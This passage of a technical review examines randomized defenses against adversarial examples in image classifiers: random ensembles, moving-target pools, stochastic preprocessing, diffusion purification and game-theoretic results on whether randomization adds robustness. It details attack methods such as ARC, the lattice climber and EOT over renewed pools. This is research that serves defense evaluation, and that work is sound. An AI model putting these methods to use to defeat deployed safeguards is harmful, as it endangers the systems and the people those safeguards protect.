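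Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that these ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, with 40.7 percent accuracy under attack compared with 45.7. That overstates the difference, because the single network's accuracy was measured with PGD, which is slightly weaker than ARC even against one network. Under ARC, the ensemble is 1 to 2 points worse than the single network on three datasets and 3 points better on SVHN. The SVHN result is the table's only sign of a gain, and it may only mean that ARC works less well against a pair than against one network.

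Averaged PGD did much worse than an attack that ignored the companion and ran ordinary PGD on the robust network. On CIFAR-10, this simpler attack would have cut the robust network's accuracy to 45.7 percent, so the ensemble would have scored at most $0.9\times 45.7+0.1\times 100=51.1$ percent, even if the companion was always right. Under averaged PGD, the ensemble scored 61.1 percent, 10 points higher. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that attacking only the robust network worked much better than averaging when the defense picked that network at least 80 percent of the time.

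The likely reason is that the companion is easy to fool. It classifies 77.6 percent of clean images correctly but none under an attack aimed at it. Raising its loss is therefore the easiest way to raise the average loss, and because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the attack can raise the average a lot this way even though the companion is used for only one query in ten. If averaged PGD fooled the companion on every image, the robust network must still have been right on $61.1/0.9\approx 68$ percent of them, compared with 76 percent on clean images. The attack would then have used most of its budget on the companion.

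Random restarts weakened the attack. Accuracy under averaged PGD was 61.1 percent with no random start, 62.8 percent with one, and 63.0 percent when the attack kept the best of ten. A more thorough search should never raise the measured accuracy, but it did here because the attack kept the perturbation with the highest average loss. As in the two-classifier example, that perturbation can fool fewer networks than one with a lower average loss. For a small pool, an evaluator can compute the expected accuracy exactly and should use it to choose between restarts.

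### Pools trained to disagree

DVERGE trains several networks together so that they have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published ResNet-20 networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 and picked each with probability one third. Each network correctly classified about 87 percent of the images perturbed to fool the other two, but none of those perturbed to fool itself.

At a budget of 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 43.4 percent under averaged PGD and 14.9 percent under ARC. The higher figure would have made the mixture about as robust as a single adversarially trained network, although none of its three networks was robust by itself. The lower figure means that ARC's perturbations fooled an average of 2.6 of the three networks. The attacker could therefore usually find a perturbation that fooled at least two, even though perturbations made for one network rarely transferred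 to the others. Two other methods for training diverse networks, ADP and TRS, also had lower accuracy under ARC than under averaged PGD, and the gap was wide for TRS.

ARC beat averaged PGD only slightly when the networks were robust and similar to each other, as with the eight that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained separately using ordinary adversarial training in the Euclidean norm. Each network had about 62 percent robust accuracy, and choosing among them at random added less than 3 points, even with all eight.

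Training networks to disagree can thus weaken averaged attacks, whether or not it makes the pool harder to fool. This applies to *DRIFT* too, so an evaluator should attack its filters individually and in groups, as well as through their average gradient.

### Choosing which networks to fool

Attacking one network at a time has the opposite weakness to averaging, because it can miss a perturbation that fools several networks together. Suppose both boundaries in the two-classifier example are at distance 0.7 instead of 0.8. The diagonal step moves 0.71 in each direction, so it now crosses both and accuracy falls to zero. ARC first moves right and fools A, then moves to a point 0.39 right and 0.92 up from the original input. That point fools only B, so accuracy ends at 50 percent.

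The table gives the expected accuracy after each attack on three pools of linear classifiers. In each pool the boundaries are perpendicular, the probabilities are equal and the Euclidean budget is 1.

| Pool | Averaged gradient | ARC | Best possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classifiers at distance 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 classifiers at distance 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 classifiers at distance 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 50% |

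With four classifiers, the averaged gradient moves the image only 0.5 towards each boundary and fools none of them. The best attack targets only two classifiers, because the nearest point beyond two boundaries is 0.85 away, while the nearest point beyond three is 1.04 away. Neither averaged PGD nor ARC finds this attack.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran a similar comparison for two linear classifiers, varying the angle between their weight vectors from 0 to 180 degrees. Neither attack was better at every angle. They describe the attacker's task as a search over subsets of the pool. A subset is feasible if some allowed perturbation fools exactly those classifiers, and the attacker wants the feasible subset with the highest total probability. A pool of 10 networks has 1,024 subsets, and a pool of 20 has about a million.

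### How hard the search can get

In an early hardness result for this search, Perdomo and Singer proved that deciding whether some perturbation causes an expected error of exactly $B$ against $n$ linear classifiers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof encodes subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to $B$. Classifier $i$ depends only on the sign of coordinate $i$, and the learner picks it with probability $p_i$. The attacker can fool any subset of classifiers by choosing the signs, so causing an expected error of exactly $B$ means finding a subset whose probabilities add up to $B$.

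But a real attacker wants the largest possible error, not a particular value. In the proof's construction, achieving the largest error is trivial because one perturbation with the right signs fools every classifier. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the best attack is hard to find.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) show in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that attacking an evenly weighted mixture of linear classifiers is NP-hard. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any allowed perturbation reaches an error of at least a given value, even with two labels and equal probabilities.

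These results give the defender little protection in practice, because the attacker's problem gets hard only as the number of classifiers grows, and most pools are small. Perdomo and Singer also prove that for a fixed number of linear classifiers, the attacker can find the best perturbation in polynomial time by checking every combination of labels. Five classifiers with two labels give 32 combinations, and each one is a standard convex optimization problem. This exact method doesn't work for neural networks, because the set of inputs that produces each combination has an irregular shape.

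### Attacks with guarantees

The lattice climber attack, which the same three researchers introduced in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023), builds up a group of fooled classifiers one at a time. Unlike ARC, it never drops a classifier that it has already fooled. It depends on the reverse hinge loss, which for a linear classifier with score $f(x)$ and correct label $y=\pm1$ is

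$$\max(y f(x),\,0).$$

This loss is positive while a classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, so classifiers that the attack has already fooled stop affecting the gradient. The average loss over a group of classifiers is zero only when each one is wrong or has the input exactly on its decision boundary. For linear classifiers, the average is also convex, so projected gradient descent with suitable settings reliably finds its minimum.

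The attack takes the classifiers in order, usually the most probable first, and tries to add each one to the group it fools. It starts from the current perturbation and minimizes the average reverse hinge loss of the group, including the new classifier. If the loss reaches zero, the new classifier stays. Otherwise the attack removes it and returns to the previous perturbation. With four classifiers at distance 0.6, the attack fools the first, adds a second, fails to add either of the other two, and ends at 50 percent, the best possible result.

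Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and under mild conditions, the attack is maximal, meaning that it could not fool any further classifier along with those it already fools. ARC and averaged PGD both lack this property. With two classifiers and suitable settings, the attack is also optimal. With more, the result can depend on the order in which it attacks them. In one of their examples, the maximal groups of classifiers that can be fooled together are $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. If the attack begins with classifier 4, it can fool only one more, so if the defense picks each of the four with equal probability, the attack causes a 50 percent error instead of the 75 percent it would cause by fooling 1, 2 and 3.

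The attack has no such guarantee for neural networks, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report that it is better than existing attacks at fooling several networks at once. An evaluator can't know in advance which attack suits a given pool, so the safest approach is to run all three and, for each image, keep the perturbation with the lowest expected accuracy.

Perdomo and Singer consider a stronger defender, whose probabilities the attacker does not know. They model this as a zero-sum game and let the attacker choose at random too. The attacker starts with equal weights on all the networks and finds a perturbation that does as much damage as possible under those weights. The attacker then lowers the weight of the networks it fooled, so that the next perturbation concentrates on those that still classify the input correctly. After 30 rounds, the attacker picks one of the 30 perturbations at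 random.

Attacking the average of the five ImageNet networks' scores left them with a mean accuracy of 26.2 percent, and the most resistant one with 55 percent. One round of Perdomo and Singer's method lowered these figures to 16.2 and 36 percent, and 30 rounds lowered them to 15.1 and 24.2 percent. The extra rounds hardly changed the mean but stopped the defender from relying on one unusually resistant network. An attacker who knows the probability of each network being picked doesn't need to randomize, since Meunier and colleagues show that a single best perturbation always exists against a fixed mixture.

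Perdomo and Singer's guarantees also depend on how the attack finds each perturbation. They tested attacks on five linear digit classifiers, each of which could see only a random quarter of the pixels. An exact search for the best perturbation left a mean accuracy of 12 percent, and attacking the averaged classifier left 31.4 percent. The 30-round version of their attack that used projected gradient descent left 34.6 percent, so it was weaker than attacking the average. Perdomo and Singer prove that their gradient method is near-optimal when some perturbation fools every classifier, but for this test they deliberately chose a budget at which often no such perturbation existed.

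### Pools that change over time

Between renewals, a moving-target defense that combines its networks by voting, or by taking the most confident answer, always gives the same label for the same image. An attacker who has the current weights faces an ordinary deterministic ensemble with exact gradients, and none of the problems with random choice apply. The defense therefore depends entirely on keeping the weights secret.

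Renewing the pool makes that secret replaceable, as Carlini and colleagues require, and limits how long an attacker can probe the current networks. However, the defender has to train new ones.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies the idea outside image classification, to protect neural networks that look for falsified sensor readings in an electricity grid. It replaces the single detector with a pool of networks, combines their decisions, and periodically updates the pool. The networks have to detect adversarial readings while keeping false alarms low. The defense is designed for an attacker who learns how a fixed detector decides by probing it repeatedly, which is a weaker threat than a white-box attacker.

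Renewing the networks makes the attacker's copy of the old weights out of date, but existing adversarial examples may still fool the new networks. How often they do depends on how much the new networks differ from the old. For instance, fMTD creates its networks by randomly changing one base model. If the changes are small, the new networks are likely to share many of the old weaknesses.

An attacker who knows how the defender builds its pools can build several the same way and look for a perturbation that fools all of them. This is EOT with the pool as the random draw. It takes a lot of training, but the attacker can do it all in advance, while the defender has to train new networks at every renewal. A fair test of a moving-target defense would therefore make the adversarial examples on some pools and measure accuracy on others the attack has not used.

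## Why does a defense weaken as its model learns to tolerate the randomness?

Random transformations damage the image as well as the perturbation, so a classifier that has never seen transformed images makes more mistakes. Defenders usually correct this by fine-tuning, which means training the classifier a little longer on transformed images. In 2018, Sharad and colleagues noted earlier findings that transformations could work as a defense if the classifier also trained on them. Gao and colleagues argued in 2022 that this training undoes the protection.

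### The dilemma

Gao and colleagues call a classifier $F$ invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if

$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x.$$

If $F$ is invariant to the random transformation, the transformation never changes a label. The defended classifier then has the same decision boundary and adversarial examples as $F$, so the attacker can ignore the random step. Fine-tuning pushes the network towards this invariance because high clean accuracy requires the right label for nearly every draw of $\theta$. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that a model that learns to recognize transformed images well is learning to ignore the transformation.

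The argument has two gaps. First, $F$ is the network after fine-tuning, so perfect invariance reduces the defense to the fine-tuned network, which may be more robust than the original. Second, the definition of invariance covers every input, including adversarial ones, but fine-tuning trains the network to be invariant only on images like those in its training set.

### Four classifiers on a line

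Gao and colleagues work out the dilemma exactly in a problem where the input is a single number. The labels, $-1$ and $+1$, are equally common, and inputs with label $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The attacker can move an input by at most $\epsilon$ and always moves it towards the other class.

The best undefended classifier is $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$. It is right with probability $\Phi(1)$ on clean inputs and $\Phi(1-\epsilon)$ under attack.

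The defense adds noise $\theta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy inputs have means 0 and 2 and variance $1+\sigma^2$, so the boundary at zero now cuts the $-1$ class in half. Write $\Phi_\sigma(u)=\Phi(u/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. An attacked input from the $+1$ class has mean $2-\epsilon$ after the noise and is right with probability $\Phi_\sigma(2-\epsilon)$. One from the $-1$ class has mean $\epsilon$ and is right with probability $\Phi_\sigma(-\epsilon)$. Accuracy under attack is the average,

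$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi_\sigma(-\epsilon)+\Phi_\sigma(2-\epsilon)\right],$$

and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the clean accuracy.

Retraining on noisy inputs moves the decision boundary to 1, halfway between the new means. The classifier becomes $\operatorname{sgn}(x+\theta-1)$, with clean accuracy $\Phi_\sigma(1)$ and accuracy under attack $\Phi_\sigma(1-\epsilon)$. A majority vote over many draws of $\theta$ returns $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$, the defender's original classifier.

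The table gives the results for $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$. Invariance is the probability that a classifier gives the same label as the undefended classifier. The last column follows Gao and colleagues in counting only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack, so it is the fourth column divided by the third.

| Classifier | Invariance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, all inputs | Robust accuracy, inputs right before the attack |
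|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 75% | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 82% | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

In the last column, the defense gains 3.5 points, retraining takes back about half of that, and voting takes back the rest.

### Gains that come from mistakes

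The result reverses when all inputs are counted. Adding the noise lowers accuracy under attack by 8 points. Retraining recovers 3 of those points and voting recovers the other 5, so the defense never does better than the undefended classifier.

The ratio rises because it counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right before any attack, and the noise makes it wrong on many of them, including half of the $-1$ class. The $+1$ class now lies further from the boundary, so the attack lowers its accuracy only from 92 to 86 percent, and it makes up about two-thirds of the inputs that still count. In the extreme case, a classifier that always answers $+1$ is right on half of the inputs, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust accuracy by this definition is 100 percent.

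Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the observed robustness results from errors and has "an unusual meaning for this literature". Dividing by clean accuracy is misleading here because the defense changes clean accuracy by 13 points, though this common convention does little harm when the compared models have similar clean accuracy.

### The theorem

Gao and colleagues extend the example to a continuous trade-off by letting the boundary sit anywhere, so that the classifier is $\operatorname{sgn}(x+\theta-k)$. Moving $k$ from 0 to 1 corresponds to retraining. Gao and colleagues make four assumptions:

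- The only defense is adding the random number $\theta$ to the input.
- The defender increases invariance during training only by moving $k$.
- The defender votes only after moving $k$, and uses enough draws for the vote to settle.
- The noise has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker's budget is 1.

They then prove that the classifier's robust accuracy strictly decreases as it becomes more invariant to recover its clean accuracy. As $k$ approaches 1 from either side, invariance and clean accuracy both rise while robust accuracy falls. Voting raises invariance and clean accuracy further and lowers robust accuracy further.

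With a budget of 1, the third step has a short explanation. Robust accuracy is

$$\frac{\Phi_1(k-1)+\Phi_1(1-k)}{\Phi_1(k)+\Phi_1(2-k)}.$$

Robust accuracy equals 1 divided by twice the clean accuracy, so it falls only because clean accuracy rises. The numerator is always 1 because the two arguments are opposites. The four classifiers score 59.4, 70.4, 65.8 and 59.4 percent (one line of the appendix has 67.7 instead of 70.4). Counted over all inputs, each classifier is right on exactly 50 percent under attack, so that measure shows no trade-off.

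The effect of retraining on accuracy over all inputs also reverses at a budget of 1. Retraining raises accuracy under attack at smaller budgets, as in the table, and lowers it at larger ones, where the noise does help. With a budget of 1.5, the undefended classifier is right on 31 percent of inputs under attack, the noisy one on 39 percent and the retrained one on 36 percent. All three are less accurate than always giving the same answer, which is right half the time.

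The theorem is therefore correct but narrow. It proves that this defense gives no protection once the defender has recovered the lost accuracy, but it is not evidence that the defense gave any protection before then.

### Fine-tuning on real images

To test whether this also happens in neural networks, Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9 percent of clean Imagenette images correctly. They defended it with a reduced version of BaRT that applied up to six transformations in random order: noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, fewer colour levels and random deletion of frequency components. They measured the network before and after 30 rounds of fine-tuning on transformed images, taking a majority vote over 500 random draws for each prediction. They attacked it using AutoPGD with 200 steps, one random draw per step and a budget of 8/255.

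Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back above 90 percent, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Stopping early did not help, because most of the robustness had disappeared before the network recovered most of its accuracy.

The attack used one random draw per step both before and after fine-tuning, which complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that attacks on networks trained with more noise produced smoother perturbations, so fine-tuning probably gives the attacker better gradients too. Part of the apparent robustness before fine-tuning may have come from gradient noise that averaging would have removed. Gao and colleagues reply that the same attack, however weak, hardly worked before fine-tuning and worked afterwards. That is enough to show that the fine-tuned defense, the one people would use, is not robust, but the robustness of the original version remains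 uncertain.

They repeated the test on Imagenette with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to 0.5. An attack aiming for a particular wrong label was almost impossible at noise levels of 0.3 and above before fine-tuning, and much more effective afterwards. They give exact figures for a similar test on CIFAR-10, where the attack took 100 steps with 20 draws each:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
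|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network with 10 percent accuracy does no better than guessing, and zero percent attack success on it is not evidence of robustness. The attack probably failed because those networks gave almost the same answer whatever the input, like the classifier that always answers $+1$.

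But the last column doesn't fit the simple version of the argument. If fine-tuning only taught the network to ignore the noise, the attack should succeed almost every time, as it did against BaRT. At a noise level of 0.5, it succeeded on only 18 percent of images. Noisy gradients probably don't explain most of the gap, because the attack used 20 draws per step. An attack that accepted any wrong label would succeed more often, but noise training does seem to have made this network harder to fool.

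### Two ways to become invariant

A network can become invariant to noise by learning to cancel its effect, as the toy classifier does when it subtracts 1, which leaves the boundary where it was. It can also move its boundary further from the images, so that noise rarely pushes an image across, and this protects against an attacker too. Moving the boundary isn't an option in the toy problem, because the best boundary is at zero with or without noise.

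Randomized smoothing depends on the second route. Its certified radius at an image grows with $p_A$, the share of noisy draws that return the winning label. Since $p_A$ measures the model's invariance to noise at that image, more invariance gives more robustness. At $\sigma=0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the radius from 0.64 to 1.16.

For the toy classifier, the radius is the distance to the boundary. Reducing the noise raises $p_A$ but leaves the radius unchanged. At a fixed noise level, $p_A$ can rise only if the distance increases.

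Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, turned this into a training method. Let $q(x)$ be the network's label probabilities, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ random Gaussian noise, and $\bar q(x)$ the average of $q(x+z_i)$ over the $m$ noisy copies. The loss, as written out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), is

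$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L(q(x+z_i),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(x)\,\|\,q(x+z_i)\big)\Big]+\eta\,H(\bar q(x)).$$

The first term is the usual loss on noisy images. The second penalizes each noisy prediction for differing from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The third penalizes the average prediction for spreading its probability over several labels. Jeong and Shin used two noisy copies per image and reported large gains in certified robustness, matching or beating the best methods of the time with much less training.

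Their result is consistent with the theorem, which compares a noisy classifier with a less noisy version of itself. Gao and colleagues also make an exception for randomized smoothing, because it certifies robustness that the averaged classifier already has.

Perfect invariance is hard to reach. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images, while an ordinary network gets 95 percent on clean test images. Defenses that relied on vanishing gradients did no better in Gaussian noise than the undefended network, as one would expect if they had not moved the decision boundary.

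A boundary can also move too far. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses "invariance" for a different failure, in which a model keeps its prediction although the correct label has changed. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3. One model provably kept the correct label on 87 percent of MNIST test images under perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel, but it agreed with human labellers on only 12 percent of the images altered by hand within that limit. This trade-off concerns how much of the image a model should ignore, and it exists without any randomness.

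### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training moves the boundary directly, but combining it with random transformations can make it less effective. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues got lower accuracy under attack from the combination than from adversarial training alone.

*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) trained the network on adversarial examples optimized to keep fooling it after random transformations. This raised robustness by 2.5 percent on MNIST, 3.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 percent on a reduced version of ImageNet. Transforming the examples without this optimization made no difference, so the small gains came from the stronger training attack.

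Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, put the randomness inside an adversarially trained network. A small added network separates features that matter to human viewers from the rest, and the defense randomly masks a small share of the first group and a larger share of the second. Because the network trains with these masks, it learns to tolerate them, which is the situation Gao and colleagues warn about. Their EOT attack ran for only 10 steps, too few to rule out that noisy gradients contributed to the measured robustness.

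### Purifying with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defense from 2022, is the most important test of the argument. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no fine-tuning because the diffusion model restores the accuracy lost to the noise. Gao and colleagues argued that DiffPure faces the same dilemma, because adding noise lowers invariance and removing it restores invariance. A perfect denoiser would therefore leave the classifier as vulnerable as it was without the defense.

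They could not test this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, and ImageNet didn't fit in memory. They noted that DiffPure's inventors had attacked it with only 100 steps and 20 to 30 draws per step. Later evaluations justified their suspicion. According to Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6 percent in the original evaluation and 46.8 and 45.8 percent in two later ones.

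In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that the explanation by Gao and colleagues had little experimental support. They tested how much of the protection comes from randomness by giving the attacker the random values that the defense would use. A version of the defense that uses randomness only when adding noise lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew those values. A version that also uses randomness when removing noise kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the values for both steps.

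Liu and Wei ran a similar experiment. The table gives accuracy under attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Averaged gradients (EOT) | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attacker knows the random values | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The last row shows the accuracy that remains when randomness plays no part. It is not the defense's robust accuracy, because an attacker who knows the random values has more information than a white-box attacker is allowed. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores 0 percent at this budget, so the diffusion model itself gives some protection, which a perfect denoiser would not.

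The reason is that the denoiser is far from perfect. Liu and Wei found that purified CIFAR-10 images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, with average Euclidean distances of 3.6 and 1.1 respectively. But when they fixed the random values and purified many slightly different versions of one picture, the outputs were about four times closer together than the inputs. The classifier therefore receives a somewhat different picture with a much smaller perturbation. The effect grows with the amount of noise. With the random values known, accuracy under attack was 0.1 percent after 10 noise steps, 8.6 percent after 50 and 35.3 percent after 150. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers seldom restore the network's original response, and that diffusion-based ones noticeably change even clean images.

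Lucas and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2023. When they made DiffPure deterministic by adding the same noise every time, it kept 67 percent robustness, compared with 88 percent for the random version. Both figures are well above those of other researchers, so the attack was probably weak or the budget small. A weak attack would also make the deterministic version look more robust than it is. In all of these studies, some protection remains without randomness, but the amount varies widely.

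### Separating robustness from invariance

Gao and colleagues conclude that future defenses should decouple robustness from invariance, either by getting robustness from something other than variable predictions or by making predictions vary only on adversarial inputs. They suggest splitting the task into independent subproblems, each sufficient to find the right label, and choosing among them at random. A spoken keyword, for example, may be recognizable from several separate frequency bands. The attacker would then have to fool the model on every subproblem with one perturbation, and the model could stay accurate on each subproblem without becoming easier to attack.

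How much splitting the input helps depends on the type of perturbation budget. Under a Euclidean budget, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly over $n$ parts of the input has only $\epsilon/\sqrt n$ for each. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can change every part by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so splitting an image into patches does not reduce the budget. Some of the work that Gao and colleagues cite in support of splitting concerns attackers who can alter only one patch of the image or one of several sensors, where it clearly helps.

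Their other suggestion is to send each input to one of several models with different weaknesses. They cite TRS as an example, but both TRS and *DRIFT*, which takes the same approach, looked less robust under the stronger attacks described earlier.

Liu and colleagues propose improving the denoiser and the randomness separately. For the denoiser, they fine-tune the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9 to 55.8 percent under an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Clean accuracy did not fall, and the fine-tuned models also did better when the attacker knew the random values, so at least part of the gain does not depend on randomness. On ImageNet, accuracy under the same kind of attack rose by only half a point, from 35.3 to 35.8 percent. That test used 1,024 images and took about a week on eight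 GPUs.

They suggest using the randomness to make the attacker's gradients vary more. Adding noise during denoising improved measured robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy, the same trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe. A test with a fixed number of random draws would show such an improvement even if the decision boundary had not moved.

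## Does randomness ever add real robustness?

Most of the defenses covered so far looked robust because the attacks on them were weak, but some randomized classifier might still make fewer errors than deterministic ones under the best possible attack. Published proofs on this question seem to conflict. Below, error under attack means 100 percent minus robust accuracy, with one random draw per answer.

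### A mixture that beats both its members

Meunier and colleagues give a small example in which randomness helps. The input is a single number, and the attacker can move it by at most 1. Half the inputs have the label $-1$ and lie at 0. The other half have the label $+1$ and are split equally between $-1$ and 1. Classifier A outputs $+1$ only for inputs below $-1/2$, and classifier B outputs $+1$ only for inputs above $1/2$.

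The attacker can make A wrong on every input. Moving the inputs at 0 to $-1$ makes A output $+1$, and moving the inputs at $-1$ to 0 makes it output $-1$. A misclassifies the inputs at 1 even without an attack. B is the mirror image of A, so each classifier has 100 percent error under attack.

Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The attacker still succeeds on every input with the label $+1$, because both classifiers answer $-1$ at 0. But for an input at 0, a move to $-1$ makes only A wrong, and a move to 1 makes only B wrong. The attacker has to choose a move before the coin toss, so it succeeds half the time on these inputs, and the error falls to 75 percent.

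The attacker can use randomness too. If the attacker had to go first and always moved 0 to 1, the defender could reply with A and have an error of 50 percent. An attacker who picks the side by a coin toss guarantees an error of 75 percent against A, B or any mixture of them. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, which is a mixed Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of play does not matter when both sides can randomize, although the defender may only get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, since a mixture can put all its weight on one member, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is better.

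In this example, a defender could also ignore the input and always answer $-1$, which gives an error of 50 percent, compared with 75 percent for the mixture. A defender restricted to A and B cannot use that rule, and much of the theoretical disagreement is about which deterministic rules to allow.

### The theorem behind "Randomization matters"

Pinot and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion in 2020: for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier performs better. Their theorem covers binary classification with classifiers that return the sign of a continuous function. The defender first chooses a classifier. The attacker, who knows that classifier and the data distribution, then chooses the best perturbation for each input. If the defender uses a mixture of classifiers, the attacker knows the probability of each but not which one will be drawn.

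The unusual assumption is that the attacker pays for each perturbation. In one version, moving an input costs $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker maximizes

$$\text{error under attack}-\lambda\cdot\text{share of inputs moved}.$$

Pinot and colleagues justify the penalty on the attacker on the grounds that attackers have limited computation and risk being detected. Without the penalty, the game has a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing to stop it.

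Let $h_1$ be any classifier, and let $h_2$ be the classifier that does best on inputs altered by the best attack on $h_1$. The theorem is that using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives the attacker a strictly lower payoff than using $h_1$ alone, for any $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1.

This range is easiest to explain when $h_2$ gives the opposite label from $h_1$ within $\epsilon$ of the boundary and agrees with $h_1$ everywhere else. The table shows the attacker's best payoff for an input that $h_1$ classifies correctly.

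| Distance from $h_1$'s boundary | $h_1$ alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $\epsilon$ | $1-\lambda$ | Larger of $\alpha-\lambda$ and $1-\alpha$ |
| Between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ | 0 | Larger of $1-\alpha-\lambda$ and 0 |
| More than $2\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker can push the input across the boundary, which fools $h_1$ but not $h_2$, or leave it alone, since $h_2$ is already wrong there. Both options score less than $1-\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is below $\lambda$. In the second row, $h_1$ is safe, but the attacker can push the input into the strip and fool $h_2$. If $\alpha$ is above $1-\lambda$, the penalty for moving the input is larger than the chance of an error, so the attacker leaves it alone.

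The allowed range for $\alpha$ is empty at $\lambda=0$, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can perturb inputs without penalty. Robust accuracy is measured against this kind of attacker. In the toy problem of Gao and colleagues, with a budget of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.9$, the mixture lowers the attacker's payoff from 27.9 to 25.4 percent when moving an input carries a penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, the mixture raises the error under attack from 30.9 to 31.3 percent, because more inputs lie in the second row than in the first. That is probably typical of good classifiers, whose boundaries tend to run through regions with few inputs.

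### How much a mixture can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps against a free attacker. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the two errors under attack. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with one perturbation. Choosing between the two with equal probability gives an error of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p).$$

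This is lower than both members' errors exactly when $p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. In the example above, both errors are 1 and $p$ is one half, which gives an error of 75 percent.

An unequal split can never be the single best choice, because the error plotted against the split consists of straight lines that meet at one half. Boosted adversarial training, the broken defense that Pinot and colleagues built on their theorem, used a split near 0.9. Its two networks had errors of 100 and 57.6 percent on CIFAR-10, so the pair could have beaten the robust network alone only if $p$ was above 42.4 percent. For that, no single perturbation could have fooled both networks on about three in four of the images where the attacker could fool the robust one.

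For a pool of $M$ classifiers with errors $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, the mixture's error is at least the smallest of $\eta_1,\eta_2/2,\dots,\eta_M/M$ and at most $\eta_M$. A mixture of ten networks with 50 percent error each could therefore reach 5 percent error in principle, but only if no perturbation fooled two of them.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the error under attack of a mixture of any size. It is the average error of the mixture's members minus the "matching penny gap". For one input, the gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that one perturbation can fool. The paper's extreme example has one input and infinitely many linear classifiers, one for each direction, with every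 boundary at distance exactly $\epsilon$ from the input. The attacker can fool any one of them but never two at once, so choosing a classifier uniformly at random reduces the error from 100 percent to zero.

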